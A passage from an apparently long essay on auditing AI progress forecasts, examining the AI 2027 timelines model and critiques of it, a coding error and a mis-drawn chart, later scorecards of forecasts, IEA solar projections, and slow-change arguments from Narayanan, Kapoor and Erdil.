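The scenario's date of March 2027 appears only in the first row, at Jurkovic's lower threshold. If the doubling times did not shrink, the superhuman coder would arrive eight months later at the lower threshold and a year and a half later at the higher one.

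### Does the starting point matter?

The date of infinity, T₀/α, does not depend on the starting horizon, H₀. Even if you start with a horizon of one nanosecond, the curve becomes infinite after 45 months. titotal credits a Reddit user with running the forecasters' simulation from a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date for the superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

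AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues against changing the starting horizon without also changing the first doubling time. Its reason is that doublings get easier because the AIs are more capable, so a less capable AI should start with a longer doubling time. For example, a horizon of one millisecond is about 20 doublings below 15 minutes. Adjusting for this lengthens the first doubling time to 36 months, and the horizon then takes 30 years to become infinite.

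That is a reasonable way to use the curve, and it resolves the nanosecond example. But it doesn't help if METR's measurements are too high. Moss, for instance, calculated that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. Dividing every past horizon by ten would leave the observed doubling time at 4.5 months, and the curve would still reach infinity in December 2028. An audit should therefore test T₀ and α before spending much time on H₀.

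### Reasons for expecting shorter doublings

The original forecast gave several reasons for a shrinking doubling time, and titotal disputed each one. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them. But if companies held older models longer before release, those models were finished earlier than the chart suggests, so true progress has been slower. Lifland agreed to remove this argument. Another reason was METR's finding that growth had sped up since 2024, which could equally mean a faster constant rate or a temporary boost.

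A third reason was that, for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. Under the 10 percent rule, the doubling from one month to two would take about 63 percent as long as the doubling from one day to two. The critique argued in reply that a newcomer can often complete a week-long job by following tutorials, whereas a year-long job requires real experience, and that AIs have far more examples of short tasks to learn from.

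In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) sided with the forecasters on this point, arguing that someone who can sustain an effort for a year has already solved most of the problems of sustaining it for ten. Mowshowitz also objected to the demand that they estimate a long-term curve, since this comes close to assuming that a normal rate exists and that AI will return to it, but agreed that the forecasters understated their uncertainty.

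AI 2027's reply of late 2025 conceded that the original thinking was underdeveloped, but said the scenario should have given superexponential growth even more weight. The reply now relied mainly on two arguments.

The first is that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, because horizons are measured by how long tasks take people. METR made the same point in its original paper. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some point.

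The other argument is that very short tasks depend mostly on specialised knowledge, while very long ones depend on planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes. An AI that gets better at these skills should improve at many kinds of long task at once.

The first argument strongly supports a bend at some point, but it doesn't show that the bend begins at 15 minutes. The authors accept that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite, though they think this unlikely. Lifland's intuition was that substantial acceleration would begin at horizons of weeks to months. Lifland also estimated how hard different doublings are, without checking what the answers implied for the model. Those estimates gave shrinkage of about 7 percent per doubling between hours and weeks and about 30 percent between weeks and years.

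Under the 10 percent curve, by contrast, the doubling time has already fallen from 4.5 months to 2.1 by the time the horizon reaches one week. The middle row of the previous table is closer to Lifland's intuition, and there the superhuman coder arrives seven months or a year later, depending on the threshold. The authors kept the same kind of curve in their next model, with a median shrinkage of 8 percent, because they had found no better curve that was comparably simple.

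### An error that showed up in the past

Running the forecast backwards exposed a different problem. In the code, the speed-up of research rose from a present value m₀ to a final value m₁ according to

m = m₀ × (m₁/m₀)^p,

where p is the share of the way to the superhuman coder. For dates before the forecast began, p is negative, and m eventually falls below 1. titotal found that it was about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean that AI tools were then holding research back. It also made research in 2025 about 66 percent faster than in 2022 because of AI, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI made it only 3 to 30 percent faster than it would have been without AI.

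Lifland had meant to apply the formula to the gain above 1:

m = 1 + (m₀ − 1) × [(m₁ − 1)/(m₀ − 1)]^p.

The corrected speedup can never fall below 1. With Lifland's values of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the superhuman coder, research is 1.87 times as fast at the halfway point, compared with 3.06 times in the code before the fix. According to the AI Futures Project, fixing the error made the median date nine months later.

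So the forecast contained an acceleration its authors didn't know about. It was part of the departure they had stated and argued for at length, so an auditor should check the size of stated departures too. A reader who looked only at the forecast years would probably have missed it, because a threefold speed-up looks unremarkable in a scenario about fast progress.

The 10 percent curve does quite well in the same test. Without any help from AI research, it gives GPT-3 a horizon of about four seconds in mid-2020. METR's figure is two seconds, and the constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives 0.14 seconds. After fixing the code, the AI 2027 team also found that their superexponential case matched past horizons better than before, but they called this partly luck because they had not tested it before publication. They also doubt that GPT-3's two seconds means much, since the short tasks behind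 that figure differ from the rest.

### The graph that did not match the model

The best-known picture of the forecast was a chart in a side box of AI 2027, which showed past time horizons continuing along a steep curve. According to the caption, each doubling gets 15 percent easier, but the forecast used 10 percent.

The curve didn't follow the 15 percent rule either. titotal read dates off the chart and found that going from 8 to 16 seconds took about a year and a half, while going from 16 to 30 seconds took only a year, a drop of a third instead of 15 percent. The chart also placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and omitted GPT-2 and GPT-3.

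The AI 2027 team confirmed that the curve was a simplified illustration, not output from their model, and later found a mistake in its code. The code applied the 15 percent reduction to each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon instead of each doubling of the horizon, so going from 2 to 4 doublings counted as a single step, as did going from 4 to 8. Lifland had planned to replace the curve with a real model run but ran out of time.

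The mistake mattered because Alexander and Kokotajlo had cited new models landing near the curve as support for their forecast, though Kokotajlo added that it was too early to tell. The AI Futures Project notes that the published curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the model, so the new results would have looked even better against the real forecast. That is true of the speed of progress, but the project also concedes that the results were little evidence of whether doubling times were shrinking, which was the controversial part.

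### What the corrections did to the date

In May 2025, before the nine-month fix, Lifland revised the model in response to comments from another critic, Peter Johnson. The table shows the main changes to the median date that the time-horizon method gives with Lifland's inputs.

| Change | Effect on the median |
| --- | --- |
| Research gains face diminishing returns | 13 months later |
| Coding error in the research speed-up | 9 months later |
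| Shrinking doubling times may begin only at longer horizons | 5 months later |
| Uncertainty about how much progress comes from software | 3 months later |
| Uncertainty about how fast doubling times shrink | 1 month later |

The separate effects don't add up exactly, partly because each comes from a limited number of simulations. Together with some smaller changes, they moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55 percent to 30 percent.

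The December 2025 rebuild of the model moved the median for full coding automation three to five years later than in the April version. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes the delay mainly to better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research, although the public debate had been mostly about the superexponential curve.

The critique concluded that people should not base life decisions on such models. The forecasters replied that anyone deciding whether to spend years at law school, for example, already has to make some assumption about AI, and that a flawed explicit model is better than intuition alone. They also paid the two critics $500 each. For an auditor, the published code was the most valuable part of the exercise, because outsiders could not have found the nine-month error without it.

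### The record for 2025

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. Overall, the measured quantities had progressed at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In July, with more data, they raised this estimate to about 75 percent.

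The 65 percent figure comes from averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions instead gave 75 percent in the original analysis, with a median of 84 percent.

| Series | Result for 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| 80% time horizon, against a central run of the April 2025 model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| 80% time horizon, against the published graph | 0.66 times the predicted pace |
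| OpenAI's annualised revenue | About $20 billion; the scenario had $18 billion |
| Valuation | Reached $500 billion four months late |
| SWE-bench Verified | Well behind |
| AI's contribution to research speed | Behind |
| Compute | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

The two horizon figures use the same measurements. Anyone who compared those measurements with the wrongly drawn graph would have concluded that progress was a third slower than predicted, when it was on schedule according to the actual model. An auditor who wants to grade a scenario years later should therefore save the model's output as well as the chart.

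The close match of 1.04 is weak evidence for shrinking doubling times. In the calculation above, the horizon after 12 months is 1.9 hours if doubling times shrink and 1.6 hours if they do not. ErnestScribbler found that measurement error could shift METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3, so no result from 2025 could have distinguished the two cases.

Research speed-up lags the scenario because, during 2025, the forecasters lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping at the start of that year. By the end of 2025, their estimate had only just reached the level they had originally assumed for the start. A scenario can fall behind because its starting value was too high, even if growth afterwards is on schedule.

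At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected compute and staff numbers to grow more slowly in later years, so they put this period between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### Ahead of schedule in November 2026

The forecasts then moved earlier. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that his median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the group's dates moved slightly earlier again. The largest change followed METR's assessment of research at Anthropic.

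Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of Anthropic's roughly twofold acceleration. Four-fifths of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7, which matches their own estimate that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. They estimate that the scenario reaches that level five months later.

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model, with Kokotajlo's inputs, had assigned a probability of less than 4 percent to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026. That is a surprise of more than 4.6 bits.

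The authors now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50 percent chance of one before 2029. They reached the new dates by several routes:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
| --- | --- |
| Keep only those model runs that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up by now | February 2027 |
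| Extend recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's own data on how much of its research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |

These methods are not independent, because several rely on data from Anthropic and the first two depend on METR's estimate, whose range began at 1.3-fold. The earliest date also comes from selecting runs that match a single observation. Also requiring the runs to have a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026 made the predicted date later. The authors published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted these would change the main conclusions.

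If METR's estimate is right, AI began to speed up AI research in 2026, earlier than in AI 2027's story. That supports the departure from the trend that AI 2027 stated. It is much weaker evidence for the curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the last, because faster research would make time horizons grow faster even if each doubling still required the same amount of progress.

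An auditor in 2025 would have been right to replace AI 2027's shrinking doubling times with a constant one and to ask for better evidence. The resulting forecast would have been later, as AI 2027's own forecast became after its errors were fixed, but present evidence suggests that the auditor's date would have been too late. An unstated trend break is a flaw in the argument because readers can't weigh an assumption they haven't been told about. Finding one is a reason not to accept the scenario's date, but it doesn't show that the date is wrong, because the break may still happen.

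## Scenarios of slow change and the breaks they assume

AI 2027 needed growth to speed up, but a scenario in which little changes can also need a trend break. If time horizons double every 131 days, AI that is only slightly better in 2030 than it is today would be a large departure from the trend. Readers rarely ask for an explanation, because slow change sounds like the cautious assumption.

### Solar power at the International Energy Agency

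Energy forecasters have made this mistake for decades. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes scenarios for the coming decades in its annual World Energy Outlook. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, charted how much solar capacity each edition expected the world to add per year. According to pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020), the chart shows that the agency's solar forecasts had been badly wrong every year since 2002.

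In the 2012 edition's forecast, total solar capacity grows from 67 gigawatts to about 600 by 2035. Business Insider describes a later forecast of about 50 gigawatts of new capacity a year, with growth levelling out in 2017 and then declining. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reports that yearly additions fall to 90 gigawatts by 2035 in the 2018 edition's baseline scenario.

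| Forecast | What the IEA expected | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 edition | About 600 GW in total by 2035 | About 600 GW by the end of 2019 |
| Forecast for 2017 | About 50 GW added a year, then a decline | More than 90 GW added in 2017 |
| 2018 edition | 90 GW added in 2035 | More than 450 GW added in 2024 |

Constant annual additions still look like healthy growth on a chart of total capacity. If the world has 400 gigawatts and adds 100 every year, the total rises in a straight line, but its growth rate falls from 25 percent in the first year to 20 percent in the second and 17 percent in the third. Actual annual additions doubled about every three years between 2012 and 2024.

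*A quick investigation of solar PV projections* points out that the IEA raised its starting point in each annual edition to match the latest installations, but kept its projections for later years at about that level.

In the IEA's defence, its main scenario included only policies that governments had already adopted or announced, so it was not a prediction, much like a current-law budget baseline. But even the IEA's most progressive scenarios were far too low on solar, according to pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025), so this convention can't explain the whole error. The article also describes a study of every World Energy Outlook from 1993 to 2022, which found that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate. Assuming slow change therefore worked well for total demand but not for solar, which was a small, fast-growing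 part of the total.

The IEA has since raised its forecasts a lot, and Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* describes one large correction. *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (Evans and Viisainen, 2024) reports that solar generation quadruples by 2030 in the 2024 edition. That is a doubling roughly every three and a half years, close to the past rate. Solar growth has to slow eventually, but the IEA repeatedly forecast that it would slow right after the latest data point.

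### Assumption drag

In *Forecasting*, the political scientist William Ascher (1978) examined fifty years of expert forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. He concluded that a forecast's accuracy depends mainly on its core assumptions (the forecaster's basic picture of the situation) and much less on the method. He used the term "assumption drag" for the habit of keeping a core assumption after the data have contradicted it. American population forecasters, for example, went on assuming low birth rates after the baby boom had begun.

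The IEA updated its figures every year and still showed assumption drag, so new data alone don't correct it. A more elaborate model doesn't help either if the old assumption is one of its inputs.

The one-year wait proposed earlier before accepting a trend break adds some delay when the break is real. Setting a date for the next review at least keeps that delay from growing.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

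In October 2026 Todd scored forecasts of AI progress over the previous eighteen months and found that almost everyone had expected it to be slower. The general public underestimated it most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen within six months tended to take six to eighteen.

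Several of the forecasts come from LEAP, a panel that Todd joined in August 2025. The benchmarks in the table include FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers software can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro, which tests programming.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
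| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |
| AI companies' annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion; Todd: $225 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | AI 2027: $38 billion | About $65 billion |

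Todd's forecasts of time horizon and AI-assisted work were roughly on track, and three forecasts fell within their stated intervals. The two clear misses, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were much too low. Todd had not expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97 percent until 2030.

Scoring in October exaggerates how much the forecasters underestimated, because a forecast for December can already have proved too low by then but usually can't yet have proved too high. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion, for example, may still prove far too high.

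Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* avoids this problem by scoring a separate survey at the end of the forecast period. The survey's forecasters had no general bias towards slow progress. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40 percent, against a result of 40.7) and on RE-Bench, too low on two other benchmarks, and too high on SWE-bench Verified (88 percent, against 80.9).

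The largest miss in Todd's review was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that in November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's AI, Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It came about 28 years before the survey's median date.

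It is hard to say which trend the researchers expected to bend, because no measured series linked benchmark scores to the solution of famous open problems. Todd, who had given such a result only a 7 percent chance by December 2027, reports having wrongly expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new ideas. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) discusses its author's January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Within months the author decided it had failed, though the case later turned out to be somewhat ambiguous.

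### Halfway between two trends

Todd has a more general explanation for the forecasts that were too low. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. The table applies this halfway method to the time-horizon growth rates given earlier.

| Assumption | Doublings a year | Growth over two years |
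| --- | --- | --- |
| Old trend returns | 1.6 | 9-fold |
| Halfway | 2.45 | 30-fold |
| New trend continues | 3.3 | 97-fold |

The halfway figure is a reasonable hedge for someone who has to give a single number, since it is off by a factor of only about three if either trend holds. It needs a separate justification as a scenario, though. If reasoning models had given AI a one-off boost, growth should have returned to the old rate, and if they had changed the trend, growth should have stayed at the new rate. Neither case would produce a slowdown that stops halfway, so a scenario writer would do better to use both baselines.

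Todd also underestimated gains at low scores. A rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent, but Todd had treated it more like a rise from 10 to 12. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports that later forecasts have been more accurate.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025, less than two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to take decades. By "normal" they mean comparable in importance to electricity or the internet. They reject fast takeoff and describe a world in which AI is far more advanced than it is today but people and organisations remain in control.

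An auditor has to supply missing figures before applying all the audit steps used on AI 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome without giving probabilities, and "decades" is too vague to turn into a growth rate.

One possible threshold is the amount the world pays for work that people can do remotely, which Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, estimates at about $20 trillion a year. If OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of $100 billion tripled every year, it would reach that level in less than five years. To take twenty years, it would have to grow by an average of only 30 percent a year. Narayanan and Kapoor don't use this threshold, but a much lower one, such as $2 trillion, would require an even sharper slowdown, to 16 percent a year.

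Their reason for expecting slow change is that a technology has to pass through several stages before it affects the economy. Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, gives an example from law:

- **Invention:** a company trains a better language model.
- **Innovation:** someone builds a legal research tool with it.
- **Diffusion:** law firms adopt the tool in large numbers.

Each stage has its own speed limit. In factory electrification, a standard example from economic history, owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, once they had redesigned their factories around many small motors.

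This argument is itself an extrapolation from how slowly earlier technologies spread. Some current data support it. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Erdil calculates that extrapolating labour's share of the American economy would put full automation of remote work a century or more away. On those measures, rapid transformation is the scenario that departs from the baseline.

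Adoption has at least two plausible baselines, AI companies' revenue and the spread of electricity and the internet. Revenue measures AI adoption directly but covers only a few years. The records for electricity and the internet are much longer, but AI may not spread the way they did. Those records would be a poor guide if AI changes what it means to be human more than any technology before it, as *AI is not normal technology* argues it might.

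### What Narayanan and Kapoor now expect

Narayanan and Kapoor's later writing makes it clearer which trend they expect to stay slow. In September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers who had come to agree with them because GPT-5 was disappointing might have misunderstood their argument, which concerns what happens after developers improve a model. In November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but that the speed of human and organisational change limits how fast AI transforms society. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years.

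A scenario can therefore follow the historical trend for adoption and still depart from the trend for capabilities. Its author can cite Narayanan and Kapoor to explain why offices in 2032 have barely changed, but not to explain why the models of 2032 are barely better than those of 2026, which would be a separate slowdown with its own cause.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also changed what they say about recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. In the 2025 guide, they said their thesis would hold even if AI improved its own capabilities. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. The later version is easier to check because Narayanan names an event that could end the trend.

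Narayanan doubts that the event is close. In a note on data from Anthropic, Narayanan compares AI research with software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. These teams release software moderately faster, but it is unclear whether users are better off. Even if AI can do every task that someone can specify, Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck because the work between tasks is hard to formalise. In tests by Kapoor and colleagues, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote.

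In its assessment of Anthropic, METR attributes most of a rough doubling in the company's pace to AI, which is evidence against this view. But the assessment covers one kind of work at one company, and slow diffusion should matter least inside an AI company, where the people who build a model can use it immediately. It doesn't show that hospitals or law firms will adopt AI any faster.

### Erdil's stated slowdown

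Erdil, who was at Epoch AI in April 2025, stated the slowdown in his forecast explicitly and quantified it. He extrapolated the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia because it includes sales to technology companies as well as AI developers. If that revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach the $20 trillion threshold in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 Nvidia's annualised revenue had risen by roughly $20 billion every quarter, and at that pace reaching the threshold would take centuries. Erdil chose a path between the two, with the growth rate falling by about 30 percent with each doubling.

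Each doubling here takes about 43 percent longer than the last, whereas each doubling in AI 2027 took 10 percent less time. The next table shows how long seven doublings would take if the first took a year.

| Fall in growth rate per doubling | Time for seven doublings |
| --- | --- |
| None (exponential) | 7 years |
| 15% | 12 years |
| 30% (Erdil) | 26 years |
| 50% (linear) | 127 years |

Erdil wrote that the exact figure affects the date but not the conclusion, because any slowdown would lead to multi-decade timelines. But in the table, only a substantial slowdown leads to timelines that long. At 15 percent, the delay is five years and the total is only twelve years.

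Erdil's main precedent for a slowdown is the dotcom boom. Internet companies' worldwide revenue roughly doubled every year in the 1990s, then grew about ten times more slowly. After inflation, it has doubled at most twice since 2000. This shows that such growth can slow abruptly, but one boom is little help in predicting when the next will end. Between when Erdil wrote and mid-2026, AI companies' revenue growth sped up instead of slowing.

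A second calculation contains a less obvious slowdown. Erdil expects AI to need at least as much computing power as human brains use for the same work. He estimated that spending $10 trillion a year could buy 10²⁶ operations per second in twenty years, about ten times his estimate for all human brains together. Nvidia's data-centre chips provided about 4 × 10²¹ at the end of 2024, so capacity would have to grow about 1.66-fold a year to reach 10²⁶ in 2045. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales recently have, it would reach that level around 2036. Limited money could plausibly explain the slowdown, since $10 trillion a year is an enormous sum, but Erdil doesn't say when it begins.

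### Bottlenecks and the date of 2040

By November 2026 Erdil was at Google DeepMind and had a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. In a discussion titled *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms so effectively that progress speeds up enormously without many more chips or much more real-world data. Erdil gave it a 10–20 percent chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not.

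Erdil's 2025 article gives several reasons for doubt. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, so millions of AI researchers could be left waiting for the same chips. Research also involves more than writing code and interpreting results. Many important methods help only at large scale, so they are hard to discover in small experiments. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses the same problem, using the transformer (the design behind most language models) as an example. One participant, Tom Davidson, doubts that a shortage of data would stop the feedback loop.

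Erdil also relies on Moravec's paradox, the observation that some tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and the reverse. He estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at tasks where an AI has to act as an agent. He therefore expects AI's advantage in speed and cost to shrink as it takes on more of what people do well.

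Doubting an intelligence explosion is not necessarily assumption drag. Naam, who foresaw the solar boom in 2011 when the IEA did not, is also sceptical of an explosion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

Most of these bottlenecks are reasons why progress might not accelerate, and a scenario that only leaves out acceleration stays on the baseline. But the extrapolation in Erdil's 2025 article, which assumed no acceleration or slowdown, reached full automation of remote work around 2033. A median of 2040 for all work could be later partly because physical work takes longer to automate. For remote work alone, a date that late would require growth to slow, and a shortage of chips for experiments doesn't by itself explain why revenue growth would slow.

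Erdil's dates for automating remote work have moved earlier. In *AI Timelines*, an earlier discussion with Kokotajlo and Cotra, his median for automating 99 percent of remote jobs was forty years away. In April 2025, his median for all remote work was about twenty years away. The definitions differ and there are only three dates, so this is weak evidence of assumption drag. Another large move in the same direction would be a reason to re-examine the assumed slowdown.

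### Which line bends, when, and why?

Anyone writing a slow scenario should say which trend slows, when and why. Suppose a scenario starts in January 2027 with a 50% time horizon of 50 hours and reaches only 500 hours by January 2030. At the baseline rate of one doubling every 131 days, the horizon would reach about 16,500 hours, 33 times the scenario's figure. The scenario therefore assumes a break in the time-horizon trend.

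The two endpoints don't show when growth slows. It could slow immediately to one doubling every 330 days, or continue on trend until March 2028 and then stop completely. In January 2028, the horizon would be about 108 hours in the first version and about 345 hours in the second. The ratio between them is larger than the factor of 2.3 by which systematic measurement error might shift METR's horizons, so readers could probably tell the two versions apart after one year.

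The cause given for a slowdown has to fit the date the slowdown starts. In 2028 or 2029, the leading AI companies could run out of room to increase their share of the world's chips. That might help explain a sharp slowdown in March 2028, although it would not be enough to explain a complete stop. It could not explain a slowdown that starts in January 2027, which would need a cause already present by then, such as companies running out of room to scale up reinforcement learning.
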